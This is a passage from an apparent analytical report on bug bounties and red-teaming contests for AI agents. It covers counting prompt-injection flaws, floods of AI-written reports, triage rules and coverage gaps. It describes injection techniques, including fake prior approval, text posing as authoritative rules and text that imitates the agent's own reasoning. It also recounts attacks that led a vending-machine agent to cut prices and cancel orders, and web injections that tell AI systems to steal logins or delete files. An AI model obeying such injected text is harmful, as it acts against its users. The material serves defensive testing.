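The largest family of attacks in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena shows how much this choice matters. Its 63 successful attacks all used one template, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical company that is responsible for all nine models and pays $1,000 per flaw.

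| What makes two attacks the same | Number of flaws | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Up to 63 | Up to $63,000 |
| Template | 1 | $1,000 |
| Weakness exploited | 1, possibly shared with other families | $1,000 or less |
| Repair required | Perhaps 1 to 21 | $1,000 to $21,000 |

The first count is at most 63 because the same text could appear under more than one model or scenario. By this definition, a text with one word changed counts as a new flaw.

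Grouping attacks by template requires deciding how similar two texts must be. Dziemian and colleagues used software that linked texts above a chosen level of similarity, then put all connected texts into one family. Two texts that were not very similar could therefore end up in the same family if a chain of intermediate versions linked them. The researchers also searched only the 2,679 attacks selected for their benchmark, so the full set of successes may contain larger families.

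One participant wrote all 63 attacks, so they are not rediscoveries. Only one family had several authors. Nine people contributed its 19 attacks, but they may have adapted a trick they already knew.

Judging duplicates by the weakness they exploit comes closest to how Google identifies duplicate software bugs, but people can define a weakness as broadly or narrowly as they like. Four of the Arena's families, with 98 attacks between them, present the attacker's text as rules or controls that have authority over the agent. A reviewer could reasonably call that one weakness. Another could say that every prompt injection exploits the same weakness, since language models don't reliably separate instructions from data.

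#### Why scenarios and wording are poor guides

Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a competition that the computing company ran with a center at UC Berkeley. Twenty-two teams each built an attacking agent and a defending agent on the same open model. In the final phase, the attackers won 1,433 times across 21 scenarios. The organizers sorted the winning attacks into ten clusters. Four of these, with 664 attacks in total, each worked in several scenarios. For example, a false claim of prior approval fooled both an agent that handled expenses and one that reordered industrial supplies. The other six clusters were each concentrated in one scenario.

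Conversely, attacks from three different clusters succeeded in a single email-sorting scenario. A company that counted each scenario as one flaw would therefore count some tricks several times and treat other, distinct tricks as the same flaw.

About 9% of the winning attacks had an almost identical version that failed, sometimes because of a single word. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but they show that when one version of an attack stops working, a company should test several rewordings before assuming it has repaired the flaw.

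#### Choosing a definition

For payment, it is probably best to define a distinct vulnerability by the repair it requires, because this reflects what the company can do with a report. Suppose one attack template makes an office assistant forward private emails and delete calendar events. If the company has to add a confirmation step for forwarding and remove the permission to delete events, those are two repairs, and the participant should get two rewards. If retraining the model stops both attacks, one reward is enough.

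The company may not know for weeks which repair it needs. It could pay one reward as soon as it confirms a new template, then add more if the attack leads to further repairs. If a reworded attack still works after the repair, the company should treat the next report of it as new. This would give the company a reason to avoid filters that block only one phrase. A limit of perhaps three rewards per template would stop participants from collecting money indefinitely for small changes.

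Counting repairs works poorly for research, because two companies may respond to the same attack differently. Counting attack templates works better, as long as the organizers choose the similarity rule before they see the results. Two people could also separately sort a sample of the attacks by weakness to see how much the count depends on judgment.

Capture-recapture can help organizers decide whether to keep looking for flaws only if they count flaws in a sensible unit. If two groups write 4,000 and 3,000 successful attacks and only two texts match exactly, counting each text as a separate flaw gives an estimated total of six million. Counting all prompt injection as one weakness gives an estimated total of one, because both groups have found it.

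Organizers should publish the number of finders alongside the number of templates, so that readers can tell whether one person reworded an attack or several people found it independently. The entry for the Arena's largest family would be 63 attacks, 21 scenarios, one template and one finder.

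## Keeping invalid reports from overwhelming reviewers

Most reports to software bounties don't describe anything the program will pay for, and this was true long before AI tools could write them. Google once estimated that about 90% of submissions through its reporting form had little or no practical significance for security. The security company Sophos has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 reports (19%) sent to its public program since 2017.

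### When a guess is worth sending

Suppose a report costs its author c to produce, has a probability p of being valid, and earns a reward b if it is. On average, sending it pays when:

p > c / b

Someone who spends four hours on a report, and values their time at $50 an hour, needs at least a 20% chance of being right to break even on a $1,000 bounty. If an AI tool produces the report for $1, a 0.1% chance is enough.

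The program's costs don't fall in the same way. If a reviewer paid $100 an hour takes 45 minutes to check a report, each review costs $75. The program then spends $375 on review per valid report if one in five is valid, and $75,000 if one in 1,000 is. A real queue would also contain better reports, since 0.1% is only the lowest chance of being valid that makes a report worth submitting, but review can quickly come to cost more than the rewards as the share of valid reports falls.

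People used to have to understand the code, reproduce the problem and build a demonstration to write a convincing report, so few of them sent guesses. They no longer have to, and Bugcrowd blames this change for its own troubles.

Some senders don't need the reward. Bugcrowd linked some accounts to security firms that appeared to be sending thin reports and using the reviewers' verdicts to train AI systems. If a verdict is worth $5 to such a firm, a report that costs $1 to produce is worth sending even with no chance of a reward. Lower rewards wouldn't stop these firms. Giving unproven accounts less detailed replies might, but honest beginners would then learn less from their mistakes.

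### What programs reported in 2026

curl, a data-transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations, ended its bounty in January 2026. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had tried milder remedies first. According to LWN, Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, though not enough. Bugcrowd notes that curl received 20 reports in early 2026 and that none identified a vulnerability.

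Stenberg (2025) had warned in *Death by a thousand slops* that ending rewards would discourage some highly skilled people and might not stop the bad reports, because many of the people sending them sincerely thought they were helping. Reports did become less frequent at first, but curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Worthless AI reports had already arrived there when Stenberg (2026) wrote in a weekly email on February 12 that it was too early to draw conclusions.

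The curl project returned to HackerOne in March. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, which summarizes a later post by Stenberg, says that report volume doubled again while the share of confirmed vulnerabilities recovered to about 15% or 16%. By late May, according to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and the quality of the reports was higher than ever.

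Bugcrowd's queue grew by more than 334% in three weeks. In March the company announced permanent bans for people who mass-produce low-effort reports. Anyone with ten invalid reports must now prove their identity, and ten in a row can lead to a 30-day suspension. Lee writes in *Navigating the AI Wave*, an account from HackerOne, that report volume at least doubled across the industry after new AI models came out in February. Public programs had more trouble than private ones, and those covering open-source code had the most, partly because many people ran similar AI tools on the same code.

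GitHub (2026) split its program in two in July. The public part pays $5,000 for a high-severity flaw and $10,000 for a critical one, while the invited part pays $20,000 for a high-severity flaw and at least $30,000 for a critical one. One critical finding qualifies a participant for an invitation, as do two high, four medium or seven low ones. A newcomer who qualifies with two high-severity findings therefore earns $10,000 for work that would have earned an invited participant $40,000. Future access to the higher rates may make up for the difference, but someone with a single excellent finding has a reason to look for another buyer. In May, GitHub had already begun requiring a working demonstration of each flaw. It still welcomes AI tools if people check the output.

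In March, Google also began asking participants in its open-source bounty for better evidence, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source code automatically (CSO Online, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, 2026). This evidently wasn't enough, and on October 1 Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products. It explained that "the vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid (Poireault, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). Google still accepts reports about the software's supply chain, and expects to give an update in the first quarter of 2027. Wang and colleagues had used this program as a stable comparison when they studied Google's 2024 reward increase.

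Of these programs, only curl gave a precise valid share, so it's hard to tell how much of the growth elsewhere was worthless.

### Real flaws that nobody has time to fix

Since March, curl's main problem has been the number of competent reports. Stenberg (2026) estimated that about 43% of the year's reports described "just a bug", meaning a real defect that doesn't threaten security. If curl gets 30 reports a month, about five describe vulnerabilities, 13 describe ordinary bugs and 12 describe neither. This split is rough because the percentages cover slightly different periods. Even a perfect filter for false reports would remove only those 12, leaving the maintainers with 18 real defects. The October release alone fixed 22 vulnerabilities (Stenberg, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

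SecurityWeek reports that the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of flaws in widely used open-source software, stopped accepting new submissions for a similar reason. In a statement reposted on longform.social, HackerOne said the balance between discoveries and the capacity to fix them had shifted. Node.js, which relied on this money, still accepts reports but no longer pays for them.

Bans and deposits are the wrong response here, because the reports are correct. A program can pay for fixes as well as discoveries, and Google suggested its Patch Rewards Program to people affected by the freeze. A program can also reserve confidential handling for serious flaws. Stenberg explains that since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. This reduces the work of handling reports confidentially and lets anyone help with a fix, but attackers can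 read the reports too.

### The cost of keeping bad reports out

Oyama and colleagues collected examples of the rules that platforms and programs have introduced.

| Remedy | Example | Cost to good participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation threshold | Node.js blocks people with no record on HackerOne | Newcomers have to build a record elsewhere |
| Submission limit | Immunefi allows new accounts one report a day until one earns payment | Someone with several findings has to wait |
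| Deposit | Cantina keeps the money if a report is spam | People without spare cash or ordinary banking may stay away |
| Required proof | GitHub wants a working demonstration | More work, and sometimes legal risk |
| Invitation | GitHub's private program pays more | Outsiders earn less for the same flaw |

A deposit affects guesses much more than careful work. If the author loses a deposit d when the report is invalid, sending it pays only when:

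p > (c + d) / (b + d)

Suppose a report costs $1 to produce and earns $1,000 if it is valid. Without a deposit, it is worth submitting if it has more than a 0.1% chance of being valid. A $50 deposit, forfeited if the report is invalid, raises that threshold to 4.9%. A participant who is 90% sure of a report would lose only $5 of the deposit on average. Cantina returns deposits for honest mistakes, which is fairer but requires someone to judge whether a mistake was honest.

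Submission limits do little unless the platform checks identities, because people can open more accounts. If a new account costs $2 to set up and allows four reports, it adds 50 cents to the cost of each report. In the example, this raises the lowest chance of success at which a report is worth submitting from 0.1% to only 0.15%.

Limits can also exclude useful beginners. GitHub gives people who fall short of its reputation requirement up to four initial submissions. If a newcomer's reports earned payment as often as the average report to Sophos, they would have a 43% chance of failing all four times. Bugcrowd's limit of ten consecutive failures better separates useful beginners from people who are almost always wrong. Someone who is right 30% of the time has a 3% chance of failing on all of their first ten reports, compared with 90% for someone who is right 1% of the time.

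Requiring proof can lead reviewers to reject even experts' reports. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, but reviewers closed the reports without payment because they wanted proof of exploitation, which would have required a real attack.

### Getting participants to check their own work

Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, model the conflict between participants and the organization that pays them. Participants divide their time between searching for flaws and checking what they find. They report everything they haven't ruled out. If they search for time t and check for time v, their payoff is:

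b × Φ × D(t) − W × (t + v)

Here D(t) is the number of possible flaws participants find, Φ is the share that are real, and W is the value of their time. Checking appears in the formula only as a cost, so without a rule against invalid reports, participants don't check anything. In the main example Φ is 20%, so four out of five reports are invalid.

The researchers compare three policies. The organization can require a minimum share of valid reports, limit the number of reports, or deduct money for each invalid one. The table shows the increase in the organization's net benefit under each policy, first when all participants are good at checking and then when some are worse.

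| Policy | All good at checking | Mixed ability |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum valid share | 70% | 31% |
| Limit on reports | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

The deduction does best in a mixed group because each person can decide how much checking is worthwhile. The limit is also risky because setting it slightly wrong loses much of the benefit. Even at their best settings, these policies reduce the number of valid reports. In the first case, the model's formulas give a drop of about a quarter under the minimum valid share and about a third under the limit. If rewards are too low, all three policies can drive participants away.

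HackerOne introduced tools similar to the first two policies around 2015. Laszka and colleagues cite HackerOne's claim that these tools, together with other measures, cut the share of invalid reports from 54% to around 25%. Participants had to write their own reports then, so the same tools may be less effective today.

### Rules that drive away good participants

That model has no attackers, but in the one by Oyama and colleagues discussed earlier, experts race attackers to find flaws. It treats deposits, proof requirements and identity checks as a single cost of taking part. When this cost rises, some experts leave, but attackers are unaffected because they never use the platform. The company doesn't change its reward when the platform changes its rules.

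In the main example, stricter rules reduce the number of experts from 25.8 to 8.8. If reviewing reports were free, the stricter rules would raise the company's total expected cost by 9%, because attackers would find more of the flaws first. The savings on review outweigh this increase once the review cost exceeds 0.211 in the model's own units. At that point, review makes up about 13% of the company's total expected cost, which also includes rewards and losses to attackers.

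If the company adjusts its reward whenever the rules change, however, stricter rules never help in the main example, because the company could get fewer reports by lowering the reward instead.

The model contains no worthless reports, so it leaves out the main benefit the rules are meant to provide, which is reducing spam. The example also assumes that attackers find most vulnerabilities first. When Oyama and colleagues gave attackers between 5% and 50% of first finds, the break-even point fell to between 0.03 and 0.20, which makes strict rules look better. The model is most useful as a warning about rules that burden experts as much as everyone else.

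It also provides a test that a company can apply to its own records. A rule has certainly helped if:

savings on review and rewards > loss per attack × drop in valid serious reports

Suppose a deposit saves a company $90,000 a year, but valid serious reports fall by three, and each unreported flaw would cost $200,000 if attackers used it. The lost reports could cost up to $600,000, so the company can't be sure the deposit helped. If attackers would find only 5% of those flaws, the expected loss is $30,000 and the deposit is worthwhile.

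Platforms could easily miss the harm because each remaining expert faces fewer rivals. In the example, an expert's chance of being the first to find a given flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, so average earnings rise even though the company becomes less safe.

### Automated triage

Software can do some of the reviewers' reading without discouraging anyone from sending a report. In *Agents vs. agents*, the software company Elastic describes how it uses AI for this. The company received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. Reviewing them all at 30 to 60 minutes each would have taken engineers roughly 700 to 1,400 hours.

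Elastic's system assesses each report, then independently assesses it again to challenge the first assessment. It rejects about 70% of reports at this stage. For others, it can build a copy of the affected product and try the participant's steps, which confirms the flaw about half the time. The whole process typically costs about $2 a report, and a person still makes the final decision.

In a test on 764 old reports, the system agreed with Elastic's engineers 85% of the time. But most reports are invalid, so even a program that rejected everything would often agree with reviewers. At Sophos, it would have agreed 81% of the time if reviewers had rejected every report they didn't pay for. In a separate test on 300 reports, after several rounds of tuning, engineers had accepted 68% of the reports that Elastic's system accepted. Participants will care more about how many real flaws such a system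 rejects, which an agreement rate doesn't show.

Like the judges in competitions, such a system is open to prompt injection. Elastic limits the damage by giving its AI no way to post messages or approve payments itself. This protection is essential in a bounty for agents, where a valid report must often include a working prompt injection.

### Replaying attacks on agents

Attacks on agents are often easier to check automatically than written claims about software. A participant can submit the attack text, where to place it, the user's request and the harm the attack should cause, and a program can then run the attack in a test environment. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena checked attacks in much the same way.

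Suppose an agent program receives 1,000 reports a month, of which 50 are valid, and a person needs 45 minutes to review a report. The program replays every attack 20 times. Replay accepts 45 of the valid reports and, because the judge makes mistakes, 2% of the invalid ones. People review every accepted report and the 10% of rejected reports that are appealed. The second row of the table adds 19,000 invalid reports and no valid ones.

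| Reports a month | Reviewer hours without replay | Reviewer hours with replay | Replay cost at one cent a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 750 | 119 | $200 |
| 20,000 | 15,000 | 1,800 | $4,000 |

Replay saves most of the work in both cases, but reviewers still have 15 times as much work during the flood as before it. Most of the 1,800 hours go to appeals. The program could ask for a refundable deposit on appeals instead of on reports, which would affect only people whose attacks had failed in replay. If this reduced appeals to 1% of rejections, reviewers would need 480 hours. If a stricter check, such as a secret code that must reach the attacker, also cut wrongly accepted reports from 2% to 0.1%, they would need about 200 hours.

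Long tasks might cost 50 cents a run instead of one cent, which would raise the bill for the flood to $200,000. To reduce that, the program could first run each attack three times and continue only if at least one run succeeds. This would save 85% of the computing cost of attacks that never work. But it would drop 73% of attacks that work one time in ten, which can be dangerous when an attacker gets many tries.

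Automated attackers could flood the test environment as well. Each replay gives a quick result, which the firms on Bugcrowd seem to have wanted. Some automated participants are still worth having. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* describes XBOW, a tool that reported 285 vulnerabilities and checked its findings with conventional software instead of relying on a language model to judge them.

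A program could give each verified person 2,000 free runs a month and charge one cent for each further run. Most people would pay nothing, while someone who wanted a million runs would pay $9,980. Schechter proposed that participants pay for the processing of their reports, but Laszka and colleagues note that programs didn't adopt the idea because it would deter too many people. One cent a run probably wouldn't have that effect, though $75 a report probably would. The program should also reserve some computing capacity for newcomers so they don't wait behind the heaviest users.

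Replay can't check an attack that depends on a real connected account or causes a harm nobody has written a test for, so a person has to read those reports. The program could put them in a separate queue and limit each verified person to perhaps two such reports a month, so that unusual findings don't get lost among thousands of routine ones.

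## Finding what participants leave untested

Suppose a company has run a bug bounty for its email assistant for a year. Participants have sent 40 valid reports about malicious emails and none about malicious calendar invitations. The calendar may be secure, or participants may have ignored it because other targets pay better. Or they may have been unable to test it, for example because the test accounts came without a calendar. The company should do nothing in the first case, raise the reward in the second and fix the accounts in the third, but it can't tell from the reports alone which case applies.

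It would help to know how many attempts failed. If n independent attempts all fail, the company can be 95% confident that attempts of that kind succeed less often than:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If 3,000 independent attacks all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is 0.1%. If only 15 are tried and all fail, the limit is 18%. Organizers of a standing bounty usually can't calculate this limit, because participants report their successes and not their failures.

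Competitions do record failures, but participants choose where to spend their time. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 main scenarios. Opus faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 per scenario. If all 324 attempts in a scenario failed, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.9%. But Dziemian and colleagues warn that participants spread their effort unevenly, and in a scenario with only 20 failed attempts, the true rate could be as high as 14%. These upper limits also apply only to the kinds of attack people tried, so 3,000 failed rewordings of one trick are little evidence of whether a different trick would work.

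### Uneven attention in software

Atefi and colleagues compared the flaws that company insiders and outside participants reported in Chromium and Firefox. The two groups' reports differed significantly in the type and severity of the flaws and in the releases, components and programming languages affected. In Chromium, 79% of outsiders' reports concerned public releases, compared with 50% of insiders' reports. Insiders most often found code that reads or writes outside its allotted memory, while outsiders most often found code that uses memory after the program has freed it. In Firefox, outsiders reported the most flaws in the part that handles the structure of web pages, and insiders in the part that compiles JavaScript as it runs.

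These differences are a good argument for having both a bounty and an internal team, since they suggest that either group alone would leave some areas thinly tested. Outsiders can also neglect an area that attackers use. XPConnect, which links JavaScript to the browser's internal code, had the most exploited flaws of any Firefox component but was relatively rare in outsiders' reports. This could be chance, since the researchers identified only 18 exploited Firefox flaws.

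#### Differences between industries

Sridhar and Ng found that, other things being equal, financial companies on HackerOne received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in the "other" category. Retailers received 1.4 fewer and healthcare companies 4.6 fewer. These differences are large compared with the median program's four reports a month. But the healthcare estimate is very imprecise, and the paper's abstract describes the industry differences as not significant at the 5% level, although its main table marks the finance difference as significant at 1%.

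Banks may get fewer reports because they have better security, or because criminals can make money from their flaws more easily, so some finders sell or use them instead of reporting them. A low number of reports is therefore not enough to conclude that a bank is secure.

A company probably shouldn't judge its coverage by comparing its report count with another company's. Sridhar and Ng's main model, which included industry, revenue, fame, age and rewards, explained less than 4% of the variation in monthly reports. When they gave each program its own baseline, the model explained 39%. Most of the difference between programs therefore came from factors they hadn't measured, and a company can learn more by comparing its report count with its own past counts.

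#### Older programs

Reports also tend to fall as a program ages. In Sridhar and Ng's data, a program at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th. Walshe and Simpson seem to contradict this in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, where they plotted the reports to six programs and found a fairly constant rate after an initial burst. That burst can be intense, as when the delivery company Postmates paid $26,124 for 75 flaws within a week of launching its program.

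The two findings may be compatible. On the curve that Maillart and colleagues fitted, reports fall steeply at first but soon level off, dropping by only about 24% between the end of the first year and the end of the second. That slower decline would be hard to see on a chart of cumulative reports. Programs also vary. Twitter's reports stayed almost constant, while those of the social network VKontakte peaked months after launch.

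The rate of reports can fall because fewer flaws remain or because fewer people are looking. It can also stay steady while participants lose interest in old features, if the company keeps adding new ones with easy flaws. To tell these cases apart, the company should count active participants for each feature as well as reports.

### What agent contests leave out

In agent contests, many gaps come from the design of the contest and would remain however hard participants worked.

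| Gap | Why organizers leave it out | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in several steps | Single-step attempts are quicker to run and easier to compare | An attacker who adapts to the agent's first response |
| Long-term memory | Resetting the agent gives everyone the same starting point | Text that does nothing today but changes the agent's actions next week |
| Several agents together | Each attempt costs more, and it's hard to tell which agent failed | An attack that one agent passes to another |
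| Languages other than English | Organizers and reviewers probably work mostly in English | Safety training that works less well in other languages |
| Costly setups | Each attempt may need paid accounts, special equipment or hours of computing | Failures that appear only late in a long task |
| Private company data | Companies can't show customers' records to the public | Attacks that depend on a real, disorganized inbox |
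| Safeguards switched off | Organizers want to compare the models themselves | Whether the filters work, and any flaws they add |

The Arena had several of these limits. The attacker controlled one piece of content, and the agent had one turn to respond. In the scenarios with specialized tools, a language model generated the tools' results or the organizers wrote them in advance. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that future contests include attacks in several steps, and plan to use more real tools and real transcripts.

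Cost alone could explain some of the other gaps. At one cent a run, the Arena's 271,588 attempts would cost about $2,700. If each attempt were a long task costing $5, the total would be $1.4 million, or 34 times the prize pool. To afford such tasks, organizers would have to limit the number of attempts, which would give participants less chance to experiment.

Some combinations of model and scenario couldn't be tested. Three of the Arena's models couldn't process images, so they took part in only 29 of the 37 main scenarios and skipped every one in which the agent operates a screen. This may have affected how safe they looked. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in screen scenarios and 8.9% of the time in scenarios with specialized tools, so it would have looked safer if it had skipped the screen scenarios too.

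It isn't always clear whether a gap makes agents look safer or less safe than they are. *Conartist* (2026), which tests multi-step attacks on computer-use agents, reports that Qwen3.5-Plus could use its memory of earlier sessions to recognize recurring attacks, although it may have been less sensitive to modified versions. A contest that resets the agent after each attempt would miss both this protection and any attack that works by corrupting the memory.

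### Human participants and automated attackers

Automated attackers can test the targets that people don't want to attack, but until recently they were worse than people at finding attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* compared an automated search with a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. In the search, a language model proposed variations on earlier attempts, and a second model scored the results from 1 to 10. The search had up to 800 tries at each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both methods attempted.

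The search broke 69% of the 29 combinations, while the participants together broke all of them. Three people tried every combination. The best of them broke 75%, only about two combinations more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

The crowd's perfect score is partly due to its size. If 50 people each had an independent 10% chance of breaking a combination, at least one would succeed 99.5% of the time. The search ran only once on each combination, and the researchers think several runs would have helped. If every run had the same independent 69% chance, three runs would break 97% of combinations. The real improvement would be smaller because some combinations are harder than others. People also varied in how much effort they put into each combination.

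#### Newer comparisons

By July 2026, automated attackers had overtaken people on at least one set of tasks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained against defending models that were learning at the same time. The researchers took scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, removed the human-written attacks and had automated attackers write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as people when it couldn't test its attacks, and better when it could test them on the target first. GPT-Red did better still, with a substantially higher success rate than people.

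GPT-Red may have had an advantage because it had trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models, while the Arena's participants didn't know which model they faced. But it also worked outside prepared scenarios. OpenAI gave it a description and a simulation of an agent that ran an office vending machine. GPT-Red then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

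Wallace and colleagues also used GPT-Red to help train GPT-5.6. None of the human attacks in the Arena's dataset worked on that model, although the judge wrongly counted one as a success. GPT-Red's own attacks on it in the Arena's scenarios succeeded just under 4% of the time, so a company that only replayed the human attacks would have missed the vulnerabilities GPT-Red found.

*Render Before Reading* (2026) used people and automated attackers together to test a defense that turns text into an image before the model reads it. Seven paid experts worked for 144 hours in total, at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies covering 42 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and 386 of the strategies succeeded against at least one model. Automated attackers could also break three pairs that the experts hadn't been asked to test.

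#### What each method misses

People are better at deciding what to attack. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. In GPT-Red's training, the researchers' software chose where to place the attack and what harm it should cause. A person using an email assistant might notice that it treats forwarded messages as more trustworthy than direct ones, and look for a harm that nobody had listed.

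Automated attackers don't seem to have invented many new methods, either. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports no completely new strategy in its search results. Wallace and colleagues highlight an attack that GPT-Red discovered independently, in which planted text imitates the agent's own reasoning. Participants in the Arena had already used the same general approach in late 2025, when it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified.

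Automated attackers can give every target the same effort and repeat the whole test after each update. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* concludes that they can work with any interface, while people need simple ones. But automated attackers need detailed instructions about how to attack, which people can work out from the context.

Automated attackers can also get stuck on one method. In early experiments, OpenAI's attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it trained against a single defender. Training it against several made its attacks more varied. *AutoPI* (2026) instead uses a taxonomy of attacks to steer an automated attacker toward substantially different ones. A company that uses automation to fill gaps should therefore measure the variety of the attacks as well as their success rate.

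### A procedure for finding the gaps

#### Draw a grid and record the effort

The company can start with a grid that has a row for each way into the agent and a column for each harmful outcome. An email assistant's grid might have five rows (emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents and memory) and four columns (leaking data, sending messages, deleting files and changing settings), making 20 cells. Splitting each cell by three languages and two models would make 120, too many to test thoroughly, so the company should split cells only where the harm would be serious.

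For each cell, it records how many people tried, how many attempts they made and what happened. These figures are invented:

| Cell | People | Attempts | Successes | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, leaking data | 60 | 4,000 | 35 | Repair the flaws |
| Emails, deleting files | 45 | 3,000 | 0 | Check with planted flaws |
| Shared documents, leaking data | 2 | 15 | 0 | Raise the reward |
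| Memory, sending messages | 0 | 0 | 0 | Check that people can test it |

A competition platform can collect this information automatically. In a standing bounty, the company could count attempts made from marked test accounts, if it tells participants it will. The number of people matters because 3,000 attempts by one person are likely to be much less varied than 3,000 attempts by 45 people.

The company also has to record what the agent did. *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on how to judge automated testing services, points out that an agent can appear to comply with an attack without carrying out the action. An action can also have effects that don't show in the agent's response. If the log relies only on responses, a cell could show no successes even though some attacks worked.

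An automated attacker can then make a few hundred attempts in every cell. This gives the company a minimum level of testing everywhere and often reveals broken setups, such as a calendar that never loads.

#### Pay more for neglected cells

Atefi and colleagues recommend using rewards to steer participants toward the kinds of flaw that attackers exploit. Veteran participants found more top-tier bugs after Google raised the rewards for them in 2024, which suggests that this can work.

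The extra reward may have to be large. Suppose a participant has five days to spend. If they attack the assistant through emails, they can expect to find one flaw every ten days, at $2,000 each, so they earn $1,000 on average. If they attack its memory, they need a day to learn how it works, and can then expect to find one flaw every 20 days. They will find 0.2 flaws on average in the remaining four days, so the reward for a memory flaw has to be $5,000 to make the two choices equally attractive. If they also think there is only a 50% chance that the memory has any flaws to find, the reward has to be $10,000.

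If the company pays only for successes and the neglected cell is secure, people who test it carefully earn nothing and learn to avoid such offers. The company could instead pay a fixed fee for a documented test, whatever the result. With a $500 fee, the reward in the example falls from $5,000 to $2,500. A fee gives people a reason to submit 200 careless attempts, so the company needs a way to check the quality of the search. The extra payments should end once a cell has had enough testing, or people will neglect something else.

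#### Plant some flaws

To measure how well participants search, the company can plant known flaws in a test copy of the agent and count how many the participants find. It might remove a confirmation step, give the agent a permission it shouldn't have, or restore a flaw it repaired last year. This is a form of capture-recapture, with the planted flaws serving as the marked animals.

Suppose the organizer plants 20 flaws, and participants find 12 of them along with 30 real ones. If they found the same share of real flaws as planted ones, 60%, there are 50 real flaws (30 / 0.6), and 20 remain undiscovered. But with only 20 planted flaws, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, which would leave between about 8 and 48 real flaws undiscovered.

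It is better to do the calculation separately for different parts of the grid:

| Way in | Planted | Planted flaws found | Real flaws found | Estimated real flaws | Estimated remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 10 | 9 | 27 | 30 | 3 |
| Memory | 10 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 7 |

The totals are the same as before, but the estimated number of remaining flaws falls from 20 to 10, and most of them are in the memory. With only the 27 reports about emails and three about memory to go on, the company might have mistakenly focused on emails. The memory estimate is very rough, because finding three of ten planted flaws is consistent with a detection rate between 11% and 60%. The memory could therefore have from 5 to 28 real flaws.

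Planted flaws are most useful where participants report nothing. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that a cell contains one real flaw. If participants find 80% of the planted flaws there but no real one, the chance that a real one exists falls to 17%:

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 0.17

If participants find only 10% of the planted flaws, the chance is still 47%, so the company has learned almost nothing from the lack of reports.

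All of this assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones, but they are probably easier, because staff can plant only the kinds of flaw they can imagine. That would make the detection rate too high and the estimate of remaining flaws too low. It helps to restore old flaws that outsiders found, unless participants have read about them. An agent's real weaknesses may also lie in how the model responds to language, which is harder to imitate than a missing permission check. Using an older version of the model for some tests might reproduce such weaknesses better, but it would bring back many at once, including some that nobody has counted.

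The company should keep planted flaws out of the live product, where an attacker could use them. It should also tell participants that some flaws are planted, and pay the normal reward for finding them. At $1,000 each, the 12 planted flaws in the example would cost $12,000. Refusing to pay would punish people for doing what the company asked. The few employees who know where the flaws are shouldn't take part in the program or review its reports.

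#### Hire specialists for the rest

Some cells will stay empty at any reasonable reward, because testing them requires private data, expensive equipment or weeks of preparation. The company can pay specialists by the hour to test these under a confidentiality agreement. The experts in *Render Before Reading* cost about $139 an hour. At that rate, 20 hours on each of six empty cells would cost about $16,700.

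Specialists get paid even if they find nothing, so they have no financial reason to return to the easy targets. They should receive the log of earlier attempts so they don't repeat that work, and their test copy should contain a few planted flaws. For a cell that involves memory or several agents, much of the 20 hours may go into building a working test. The company should keep that setup and offer it to the public in the next contest, since nobody may have tried the cell before mainly because it was hard to access.

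## Comparing competition attacks with those of real attackers

To decide which gaps in its testing matter most, a company needs to know what real attackers do. The evidence comes from scans of public web pages, reports by security companies and investigations of a few break-ins. Most of the attacks found this way are much cruder than those in the competitions, but all of these sources miss a great deal.

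### Prompt injections on public web pages

Google's security researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month. They looked for well-known prompt injection phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each phrase was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. Most of the early matches were harmless, because people who write about prompt injection quote attackers' phrases.

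The real injections were mostly pranks, advice on how to summarize the page, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. A few were malicious. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes some that contained instructions for AI systems to collect login details and send them to an email address. Others were meant to delete the user's files, which Google thought unlikely to work. Google saw little use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

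The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts. Chance could easily explain an increase from 50 cases to 66, though almost certainly not one from 500 to 660.

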